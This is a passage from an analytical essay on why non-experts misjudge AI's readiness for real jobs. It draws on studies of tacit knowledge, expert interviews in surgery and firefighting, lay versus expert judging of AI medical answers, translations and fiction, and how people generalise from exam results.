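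*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, provides evidence of this from an ordinary workplace. The researchers studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant trained on earlier support conversations. The agents resolved around 15% more problems an hour on average, but novices gained much more and the most skilled agents gained little. The researchers think the assistant had learned what the best agents did and passed it on to the others. But people were still handling the conversations, so the study didn't test whether AI could have handled them alone. Customer support is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning, because every exchange leaves a transcript and a record of whether the problem was solved.

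How far the objection reaches depends on which of Collins's three kinds of knowledge a job relies on. For relational knowledge, the answer depends on whether anyone has recorded it. A system trained on every circuit diagram of the TEA laser would have put the capacitor on the bench, as the physicists did. Photographs of working lasers would have shown the metal frame, but Collins notes that visitors could rely on their memories and were not supposed to take photographs. A machine can learn from examples what people have never put into words, but only if someone kept the examples. Otherwise it would have to ask, or experiment until something worked.

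Somatic knowledge is no barrier to machines in principle. A machine doesn't have to balance a bicycle the way a person does, and Collins never thought that the limits of human bodies applied to machines. In practice, developers have far more text than recordings of skilled movement, and this will matter more for automating a plumber's work than a tax adviser's.

The real disagreement between Collins and the machine-learning objection is about collective knowledge. Collins wrote that we would not reach an explanation of it by small steps from what we know now. But language is one of the clearest cases of collective knowledge, and language models have learned to use it fluently, with a good sense of what is polite, funny or out of place. Their developers did not have to explain how society works to achieve this. Collins may still be right that nobody can spell out collective knowledge, but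 a machine can learn a lot of it anyway.

Turner (2013) had already questioned whether any tacit knowledge is collective, arguing in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins's evidence shows only people interacting with one another, not knowledge that belongs to the group. If he is right, it is less surprising that a machine could learn so much tacit knowledge from what people have written to each other.

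A model mostly learns in this way what is common to many people, but the standards for a job are often much more local. The staff on a hospital ward have their own idea of a good handover, and a partner in a law firm has views about what a client will tolerate. People may change these standards from month to month without telling outsiders. A model can follow them if it gets the right examples or instructions, but these have to come from someone who knows the standards exist. At the law firm, someone would have had to tell the model which of the three dates on an agreement the lawyers would need, and the senior attorney could not have done so because he thought the job was typing.

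## What experts leave out when they describe their work

An outsider who suspects that a job is harder than it looks can ask someone who does it, but experienced people leave out much of what they do even when they try to be thorough. With practice, decisions that once took conscious thought become automatic, and people can't easily report a decision they didn't notice making. The outsider may therefore compare AI with an incomplete description of the job, like the one in the Xerox repair manuals.

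### How much surgeons leave out

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons performing a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera, while a trainee watched (*Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, 2008). All three surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and describe the steps and decisions as fully as they could. An interviewer later went through the film with each surgeon and asked detailed questions. The researchers used the answers to list 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (the paper gives 14 in one place, but its appendix lists 16). They then counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

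The most thorough surgeon explained how to do half of the steps, and the other two explained 30% and 26%. They mentioned between 25% and 43% of the decisions. One decision was how hard to push the camera without harming the patient, which a trainee can't learn just by watching.

Some of the omissions were probably harmless. The omitted steps include positioning the patient and lubricating the camera, which a surgeon might not bother to explain to someone watching. The surgeons may also have said less because they were examining a patient as they talked.

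*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three surgeons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions while teaching it, and explained how to do only 13% of the actions. This time the researchers also measured what the surgeons could recall in an interview, when they had nothing else to do. Without prompting, the surgeons recalled an average of 20 of the 46 items on the researchers' list. Detailed questions raised the average to 31.

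Interviewers recovered 11 of the 26 missing items by asking the right questions. This suggests that Sullivan and colleagues went too far when they wrote that experts have "literally lost access" to their automatic knowledge.

These omission rates could be too high, because a surgeon who did something differently from the others, or thought a step unnecessary, would appear to have forgotten it. They could also be too low, because the lists include only what at least one surgeon eventually put into words. The results are good evidence that experts can leave out a lot, but with only three surgeons teaching in each study, they are a poor guide to how much a tax adviser or a teacher would leave out.

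### When programmers asked experts for their rules

AI developers met this problem on a large scale in the 1980s, when companies and laboratories were building expert systems. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules to problems such as diagnosing an infection or configuring a computer. To write the rules, "knowledge engineers" interviewed experts and turned their answers into code. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who led much of this work, thought the main bottleneck was getting the knowledge out of the experts.

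In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe interviews in which a knowledge engineer might state a rule that an expert seemed to be following. The expert would agree, but add that anyone who had seen enough patients, or enough rocks, would know the rule wasn't really true. Donald Waterman's textbook *A Guide to Expert Systems* (1986) describes the paradox that experts become less able to explain what they know as they become more competent.

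The knowledge engineers may not have interviewed the best people, either. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) points out that senior experts may be too busy for long interviews and that people who dislike talking about their work may stay away, even if they are good at it. Employers may also judge expertise by rank or years of service, which don't always match skill.

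But incomplete accounts didn't always produce a bad system. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, chose antibiotics for serious infections. Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists grade treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who or what had chosen them. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's choices acceptable, a higher share than for any of the Stanford faculty members who treated the same cases on paper. However, a doctor still had to work out what to look for in the patient, decide which findings were worth reporting, and type them in. The program did the part of the job that experts could explain, and the doctor still did much of what they found hard to explain.

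The knowledge engineers who built expert systems also left things out when they described their own work. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years observing their laboratories. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that they described their work as writing code and building systems. She saw them spend much of their time in meetings, answering email, supervising people and looking for funding, but they didn't regard this as real work. Forsythe argued that they made the same omission in their systems, which captured the reasoning an expert did alone and ignored the conversations around it.

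Forsythe's evidence comes from a handful of laboratories. A knowledge engineer might also have a good reason to ignore meetings, since the program wasn't meant to attend them. Still, if a description of a doctor's work includes diagnosis but not persuading a busy colleague to come and see the patient, a system could do everything in the description without being ready for the job.

### Asking about one hard case

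Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, judgements and decisions behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) cites a review that classified more than 100 of these methods. The best established is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed while interviewing fire officers.

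The interviewer begins by choosing an incident that was difficult but not completely new to the expert. Klein and MacGregor reasoned that experts handle routine cases too automatically to say much about them, and that in a completely new situation they are novices. The two looked for incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.

The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly listens. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) recounts one officer's story about a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a road bridge and was hanging from the supports of a sign. When he arrived, two of his crew had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs.

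Next, the interviewer goes back over the story and builds a timeline, often with a sketch map, of what happened and what the expert knew at each point. People tend to jump around when they tell a story, and the timeline helps expose gaps and contradictions.

For each point where the expert could have acted differently, the interviewer then asks what they noticed, what they wanted to achieve, what else they considered and why they rejected it. The officer at the bridge had considered three pieces of equipment in less than a minute. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and the woman was face down. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can go on from behind.

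The last step is to ask what a novice would have missed or done wrong. At an ordinary house fire, another officer had sent a crew inside with a hose without considering an alternative. The interviewer asked whether anyone would have gone round the back and sprayed water through the windows. The officer said that people who should know better did this too often, and that it drives the fire further into the house. It might be right if nobody was inside, or if the house wasn't worth saving. An outsider could have learned from a manual to attack the fire at its source, but not how to decide which side to attack it from.

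### What fire officers and nurses reported

Klein and colleagues interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 incidents. The officers rarely thought they had made a decision at all, although the researchers had expected to hear about difficult choices between options. The researchers examined 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At fewer than 12% of these points, they found evidence that the officer had compared options. At more than 80%, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and known what to do. If someone had asked these officers to list their main decisions, they would have listed only a few.

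These figures depend heavily on the researchers' interpretation. When officers couldn't think of an alternative, the interviewers sometimes suggested one. Colleagues checked each analysis, but nobody formally measured how often two people would classify the same decision the same way.

One fire in the study suggests that people can report more of their thinking when they work slowly. The fire, at an oil pumping station, took almost a week to contain, and the local officers had little experience of anything like it. They consciously compared options in 8 of 22 decisions, usually in a group, versus 10 of 134 in the other incidents. Much office work is also slow and collective, so a policy adviser may be able to explain more of their work than a fire officer can.

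In the method's best-known use in medicine, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about babies whose condition was getting worse (*Critical Decision Method*, 1993). Of the 70 cues the nurses reported, 25 didn't appear in the medical and nursing literature the researchers checked, so someone who learned the job from that literature would have missed more than a third of the cues.

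Even a complete list of cues might not be enough. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) looks at a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. The disease's early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Some mean little individually but suggest trouble together, and a checklist of separate signs could easily leave out the combination a nurse has to recognise.

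According to Militello's 2026 account, a separate group of nurses judged the findings from this line of research to be accurate, useful and specific. Their judgment is evidence that the first group hadn't invented the cues or described a purely personal way of working, but it doesn't establish that every cue predicts illness. Nurses who trained and worked together could share a mistaken belief, and a cue might be missing from the textbooks because it doesn't work. Researchers could test the cues by recording them as they appear and checking which babies turn out to be ill.

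### Combining several experts' accounts

Since even a well-prompted surgeon recalled only about two-thirds of an operation, researchers usually combine several accounts. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about opening the airway through the neck. They wrote up each account and sent it to the surgeon to correct. They then merged the corrected versions into one document, which all six reviewed.

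Researchers can also merge cues from different experts, rather than procedures. In a project at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, Militello and colleagues collected 23 accounts of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from 14 doctors. At least two analysts read each account, listed the cues and met to agree on them. The analysts made a separate inventory for one sign, the time blood takes to return to the skin after someone presses it, because doctors checked it in different ways. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* similarly sorted 41 cues from interviews with 30 firefighters in the UK and Nigeria into five types.

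Experts' accounts are harder to merge when they disagree. A document that includes everything anyone mentioned may describe a procedure that nobody follows, while one limited to what everyone accepts may omit something that only the best expert noticed. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts may be unwilling to contradict each other in front of colleagues, so meeting to settle differences doesn't necessarily help. One alternative is the Delphi technique, in which experts answer several rounds of questions, usually anonymously, and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers planned sepsis training for nursing students by taking the key decisions from interviews and using Delphi rounds to agree on what the course should cover.

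The work is slow, which is one reason the samples are so small. Sullivan and colleagues estimated that their analysis of colonoscopy took 30 hours. Klein and colleagues' interviews generally lasted about two hours, and coding each fire then took three to seven more. But a simpler version of the method may reduce the need for specialists. Militello reports that after a six-hour workshop, psychology graduate students could get information from firefighters and naval technicians that experts and psychologists rated as relevant and accurate.

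If these methods uncover something important, people taught from the results should do better work. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to a standard lesson or one that used the merged account. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each person had taken then watched them operate on a model. The group taught from the merged account averaged 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for the others.

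That is a clear difference, but the researchers based the scoring checklist on the same account as one group's lesson, so that group was taught what the checklist covered. Its teacher was also one of the six surgeons they had interviewed, while the other group had a different teacher. The two groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) combined the results of many such studies in *Cognitive Task Analysis-Based Training*. On average, people who received this training scored about 0.87 standard deviations higher than those who received other training, which would put a typical trainee ahead of roughly four in five people in the comparison group. The benefit varied considerably with the method and the setting. With an average this large, the interviews probably produce more than good stories, although the figure will be too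 high if many studies tested people on material that only one group had seen.

### Whether the reported cue is the one that matters

Experts may give the wrong reason for a decision. One fire officer interviewed by Klein led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was very hot but strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed within a minute because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers concluded that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water. Their explanation is plausible, but the interview can't confirm it.

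Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave reasons to doubt people's explanations of their own choices in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned position. Experts could likewise name a cue that sounds sensible when something else guided them.

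Memory also introduces errors. Klein and MacGregor warn that people recall vivid and recent events most easily, and that the interviewer's questions can influence what they remember. In one study Militello cites, people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after their first interview. This suggests that the accounts are stable, but people can also repeat a mistaken account consistently.

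Researchers can check the cues by putting them into realistic cases and seeing whether experts do better than novices. The Cincinnati team did this with sepsis, wrapping a mannequin's hands and feet in ice to make them feel cold. Eighteen doctors recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 simulated cases. The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the study was too small to establish that the experts were better. A stronger test would run the same case with and without a particular cue and see whether the experts' decisions changed.

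In Militello's 2026 account, the main applications are still training people and designing technology for them. Researchers at MITRE, a US non-profit, have adapted one set of interview questions to study how people and machines work together. The adapted questions can help designers learn what people need from a machine, but they are not a way to grade the machine's work.

An AI doesn't have to use the same cues as a nurse to be as good at spotting illness. Randall Moorman and colleagues (2011) tested a monitor that scores newborns' risk of infection from heartbeat patterns that staff can't readily see. In a randomised trial with 3,003 very small babies, 8.1% died when staff could see the score, compared with 10.2% when they could not. The monitor did part of the nurses' job of spotting illness without using any of their 70 cues, but staff still had to examine the baby and decide what to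 do.

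## Second explanation: outsiders cannot tell sound work from plausible work

The heartbeat monitor was easy to judge, even for people who didn't understand neonatal nursing, because researchers could count how many babies died. Most work can't be judged by a count like this, so someone has to read the contract, translation or medical advice and decide whether it is good. Outsiders who can't do this may judge the work by its fluent sentences, tidy layout and confident tone, which AI produces even when the substance is wrong.

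In people, a professional style is a reasonable sign of expertise. Someone who writes like a tax lawyer has usually spent years around tax law and learned the substance along with the style. A language model can learn the style without the substance. In the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, an AI-drawn floor plan looked right but was wrong. AI-written code can also pass its tests even when the project's maintainers would not merge it.

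An outsider can make this mistake without thinking the job is simple. Someone might know exactly what translators do and still be unable to tell whether a translation from Chinese is accurate.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can copy the style of good answers without matching their substance. The researchers trained small language models on ChatGPT's answers, then asked 71 crowd workers to compare the imitations with ChatGPT without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and the researchers were surprised by the quality too. But on a separate test of factual questions, one model's score fell from 20% to 15% after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%.

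The crowd workers had not rated answers to the factual questions, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers they approved. Gudibande and colleagues think that people who lacked the expertise or time to check missed the errors. The models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that a developer can make a model sound more expert while it becomes less accurate.

### How missed mistakes add up

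An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share *f* of an AI's outputs has a serious flaw, and a judge catches a share *d* of the flaws. If the judge never rejects sound work, the AI's apparent success rate is

1 − *fd*

If 40 of 100 outputs are flawed, *f* = 0.4 and the true success rate is 60%. An expert who catches 90% of the flawed outputs rejects 36 and accepts 64, while an outsider who catches 25% rejects 10 and accepts 90. A third of the outputs the outsider accepts are flawed, compared with one in sixteen of those the expert accepts.

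This disagreement can persist even as AI improves. The outsider's overestimate is *f*(1 − *d*), the share of outputs with a flaw that the outsider misses, so it depends on how visible the flaws are as well as how common. Suppose a better model produces 32 flawed outputs per 100 instead of 40, but the obvious flaws are gone, so the outsider catches only two instead of 10. The outsider still misses 30. The true success rate has risen from 60% to 68%, and the outsider's estimate has risen from 90% to 98%.

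The overestimate can't stay that large as the AI improves, because outsiders can't miss more flaws than there are. If only five outputs in 100 are flawed, an outsider overrates the AI by at most five points. Those five points could still decide whether the AI is ready for the job. An outsider who has never noticed it fail will say it is ready, but a pharmacist would not approve a system that gets one prescription in twenty seriously wrong.

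The formula also leaves out false alarms, where an outsider rejects sound work. If the outsider in the first example wrongly rejected half of the 60 sound outputs, they would accept 30 sound outputs and 30 flawed ones. Their estimate would match the true success rate of 60%, even though they had misjudged 60 of the 100 outputs. Poor judgment therefore leads someone to overrate AI only when they wrongly accept more outputs than they wrongly reject.

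### Medical answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Based on assessments by four physicians, the researchers classed 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Members of the public then judged a selection of answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them. They rated 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers as valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers.

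The lay readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, and they wrongly rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones. At those rates, they would have accepted about 91 of every 100 AI answers, but the physicians' assessments supported only 56 of those.

Clear writing may have helped the AI. Readers said they understood its answers better than the doctors', even when the AI's accuracy was low. One doctor's advice on taping fingers was full of typing errors.

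However, the physicians may have rated the AI's answers too harshly because they knew an AI had written them. When three of them also rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI significantly lower than the doctors. Six other physicians rated both sets without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Shekar and colleagues conclude that physicians are biased against answers they know to be an AI's. Some of the difference may instead be because one group of raters was stricter than the other. But if the first group was too harsh, the public's overestimate was smaller than 35 points.

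The study is therefore better evidence that lay readers can barely tell stronger medical answers from weaker ones than of how bad the weaker ones were. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the 44% does not apply to current models. No one asked the readers whether AI could do a doctor's job, and a person could accept every answer and still think that medicine involves more than answering questions.

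### Translation from the parity claim to 2026

Translation researchers have argued for years about who should judge AI. In 2018, a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time.

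Hassan and colleagues noted that the machine still made mistakes and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. But their definition of parity was weak, because raters who can't tell a good translation from a poor one will also fail to find a significant difference. A finding of parity could therefore reflect the raters' limits rather than the machine's quality.

Two other teams soon re-examined the same translations. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, asked two professional translators and three bilingual researchers in language technology to rank them. The researchers were AI experts but outsiders to translation. On articles originally written in Chinese, the professionals clearly preferred the human translations. The researchers' preference for the human translations was much weaker and not statistically significant.

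The study was small, with only five raters. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, which may have made them more forgiving of awkward English. The choice of text had also made the machine look better. Half of the test sentences were originally English and had been translated into Chinese, which probably made them simpler, and on these the human translations had no advantage.

Experienced professionals did not always see the difference either. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk recruited professional translators with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. When the translators judged how accurately single sentences conveyed the Chinese original, they chose the machine's version 103 times and the human's 86 times, which is not a significant difference. When they judged whole articles, they chose the machine's version 74 times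 and the human's 104 times.

One article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine translation used three different names for it, one of which replaced WeChat with Twitter. A reader who saw only one sentence could not notice the inconsistency. A domain expert who sees only fragments of the work may do little better than an outsider.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, using entries to a 2020 translation competition. The competition's crowd workers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine entries. Professional translators, who marked every error with the whole document in front of them, ranked it above every machine. The crowd workers had a harder task because they saw a second English translation instead of the Chinese original. But when a crowd and a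 group of professionals used the same seven-point scale, the professionals again ranked the human translations first, while the crowd ranked a machine first.

For the English–German test, linguists had reworded one human translation as freely as they could. The crowd ranked it below two of the machine translations, while the professionals ranked it above all of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. Here the crowd undervalued good human work rather than missing flaws in the machine's, but this error also makes AI look better, because people usually judge AI by comparing it with a person.

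Machine translation has improved a lot since then, and the easier tests no longer separate the best systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), the report on that year's competition, is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, describes one well-known test from 2024 as mostly "solved" by top systems. The 2026 competition was harder. Its human annotators marked 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded 49% of the errors as major, according to *In the Blind* (2026). That total includes errors by small, weak models, so it is weak evidence about the best ones.

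*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 examples, covering 109 languages, that most of the leading systems tested got wrong. For each example, a contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules about what to check. One English sentence mentions two new nurses who share the men's 100-metre world record, which implies that the nurses are men. The Czech translations by Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurse".

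The team then asked 22 people fluent in both languages to score translations from a sample of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Without the rules, the human translations averaged 81 out of 100 and those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 77. With the rules, the averages were 91 and 68, so the gap grew from 4 points to 23 for the same readers and translations. The readers already knew both languages, but the rules told them what to look for, which raised *d* in the formula.

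The true gap is probably smaller than 23 points. The person who wrote the rules also wrote the human translation, which had to pass them, and readers may have felt obliged to follow a rule once they had seen it. The examples were also chosen to be hard. Zouhar and colleagues regard most of the errors marked in an ordinary passage from the 2026 competition as matters of preference. An outsider who thinks AI translates everyday text well may now be about right, and wrong mainly about the harder text that clients hire a good translator for.

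Showing the models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7% to 90%. Some rules nearly give away the answer, so this isn't a fair measure of ability. But it suggests models can often do the work once someone points out the trap, as Claude could once Mollick had told it what was wrong with his literature course. An outsider may not know that a model needs this help.

Asking another AI to judge doesn't solve the problem. Zouhar and colleagues tried six AI judges without the rules, and all six scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked human translations written from scratch about 13th on average, and machine translations corrected by a person near the top. The judge may favor literal renderings, as the crowd workers did, or the translations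 from scratch may have been less polished.

Human judges are not a fully reliable standard either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that for some languages and kinds of text, AI judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. The paper treats this as a sign of how weakly people agree rather than a reason to replace them. In Toral and colleagues' study, even the professionals agreed only modestly with each other, though more than the researchers did.

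### Fiction

Using a feminine noun for two male nurses is a mistake no matter who reads it. It is less clear that an expert who dislikes a passage of fiction has seen a flaw that other readers missed.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. Two groups of readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI, and chose the better-written one without being told which was which. The groups were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

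The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. They report odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours AI and one below 1 favours people. The approximate share of choices that went to the AI is in brackets.

| How the AI learned the author's style | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and sample passages | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
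| From further training on the author's books | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |

At first, the trained writers and the general readers disagreed about which was better. The trained writers disliked text that a detection program could identify as AI-written, partly because it contained more clichés, while the general readers didn't mind. After the AI was fine-tuned, the program flagged only 3% of the AI's excerpts, down from 97%, and the trained writers preferred the AI's work too.

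By the writers' standard, a prediction that AI could write as well as a trained novelist would have been wrong about the prompted models and right about the fine-tuned ones. The general readers had not foreseen this improvement; they had liked the AI's writing all along. But their approval wasn't a sign that AI would never satisfy the experts, since further training on the right books was enough to change the experts' verdict.

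A 450-word excerpt is much shorter than a novel. The researchers supplied the content of each passage, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that someone would have to guide the AI and edit its text to get a publishable book. The excerpts therefore show that an AI can do one part of a novelist's work to a standard that trained writers accept.

### When the customer is the judge

The fiction results raise an objection to this whole explanation. If people who buy novels enjoy what an AI writes, it seems odd to call them wrong because a graduate of a writing programme would have noticed the clichés. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their general readers are closer to the book-buying public than the trained writers are. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred passages by AI to passages by people.

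The objection is sound for work meant to please its audience, which includes much popular fiction, greeting-card verse, advertising slogans and background music. An expert may find such work dull, but it succeeds if its audience likes it. Even then, the audience has to like the whole product, and enjoying a page is weak evidence that someone would finish the book. These readers also didn't know that an AI had written some of the passages, and knowing might have put them off.

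Customer satisfaction is poor evidence that an answer is right when customers can't check it. People ask a doctor, a lawyer or a structural engineer for help because they don't know the answer themselves. Economists call services like these credence goods, because the buyer may be unable to judge the quality even after paying. Translation is an especially clear case, since most people who need a translation can't read the original.

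Many jobs fall in between. Newspaper readers can tell whether an article is interesting but not whether the reporter got the figures right. Pupils can tell whether a lesson was fun but may not find out until an exam whether they learned anything. In these jobs, a non-expert's approval is a fair measure of part of the work.

One way to distinguish a difference in taste from a failure to notice flaws is to ask whether customers would change their minds if an expert pointed the flaws out. Zouhar and colleagues' readers changed theirs after reading the rules, lowering the best model's score by nine points. A patient who learned that a reassuring answer was false would presumably do the same, but a reader told that a love story is full of clichés might carry on reading anyway. Nobody has tried this with Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers, though it would show how much of their disagreement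 with the writers was a matter of taste.

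## Third explanation: a whole job is inferred from a few tasks

Even someone who can tell good work from bad may have seen AI do only a small part of a job, and has to guess about the rest. A person who watches a chatbot draft a good contract may conclude that it could practise law. Economists make this inference more carefully when they split an occupation into tasks, estimate how many AI can do, and use the total to describe the job.

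### From an exam to a profession

In 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test US lawyers take before they can practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Eric Martínez argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that many people in that comparison were retaking the exam after failing it. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was about average overall among people who passed, and did better than only about 15% of them on the essays.

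Even a perfect score on the bar exam would not show that GPT-4 could practise law. The exam works for people because their abilities tend to go together. A graduate who can answer hard questions about contract law can almost certainly also remember what a client said last week and notice that a page is missing. Examiners don't test these things because nearly every candidate can do them, but an AI that passes the exam might not be able to.

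The roboticist Hans Moravec described this mismatch, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that people find sight and movement effortless because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting them, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent.

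A more recent example, from *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), is that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too, and tested this with 414 maths questions from an international school test. People got 67% of the questions right on average and ChatGPT 3.5 got 82%. How hard people found a question made no detectable difference to ChatGPT's chances. The paradox did not hold here in its strong form, but human difficulty was still useless for predicting which questions ChatGPT would get right.

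Participants were still less confident that ChatGPT would answer a question correctly when people found that question hard. The effect was about half as strong as when they made predictions about a person, but it should have been close to zero. Their expectations rose more when they learned that ChatGPT had got a hard question right than an easy one, and fell more when it had got an easy question wrong than a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit of judging AI by what people find difficult "human projection".

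In a second experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a question to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while the person succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard questions. After 60 rounds, 34% of those who had worked with a chatty AI with a name still chose it for both kinds, compared with 15% of those given a plain "black box".

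Projection can also make people underrate AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre, like discussing baby food when the question was about car seats. Of the parents who saw the bizarre mistakes, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. The chatbot was mostly accurate, so the bizarre mistakes put some parents off a useful tool.

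The direction of the error therefore depends on what people have seen AI do. Someone who knows about AI mainly from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis might assume that it could easily do a company's bookkeeping, which would be reasonable to assume about a mathematician. Someone who has mainly seen screenshots of silly mistakes might assume that it could do neither the proof nor the bookkeeping. Projection can explain a general overestimate only if outsiders hear more about AI's successes on hard tasks than about its failures on easy ones, and these experiments don't show whether they do.

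### How far people generalise

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then reconsidered after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 kinds of task from standard AI tests, including law, business and logic puzzles.

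For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. This is evidence against the simplest version of the third explanation, in which one impressive answer convinces people that AI can do everything.

People generalised between questions that seemed related, and were sometimes wrong. After seeing Llama-2 solve a problem about household saving, they became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

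Vafa and colleagues then trained a program to predict people's expectations and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model that was probably right, but worst for a user who wanted to be 99% sure. The researchers think the larger models do well enough to make people overconfident about the questions those models get wrong. But the eight models' scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the program was only estimating what people would expect. All eight models are long out of date.

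*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a seemingly opposite result. Participants expected an AI's different abilities to be closely linked, even after seeing evidence that they were not, and they overestimated the AI's performance relative to their own. The two results may be compatible. Vafa and colleagues measured how much one answer changed people's minds, and someone who already expects an AI to be good at everything has little reason to change their mind when it gets another question right.

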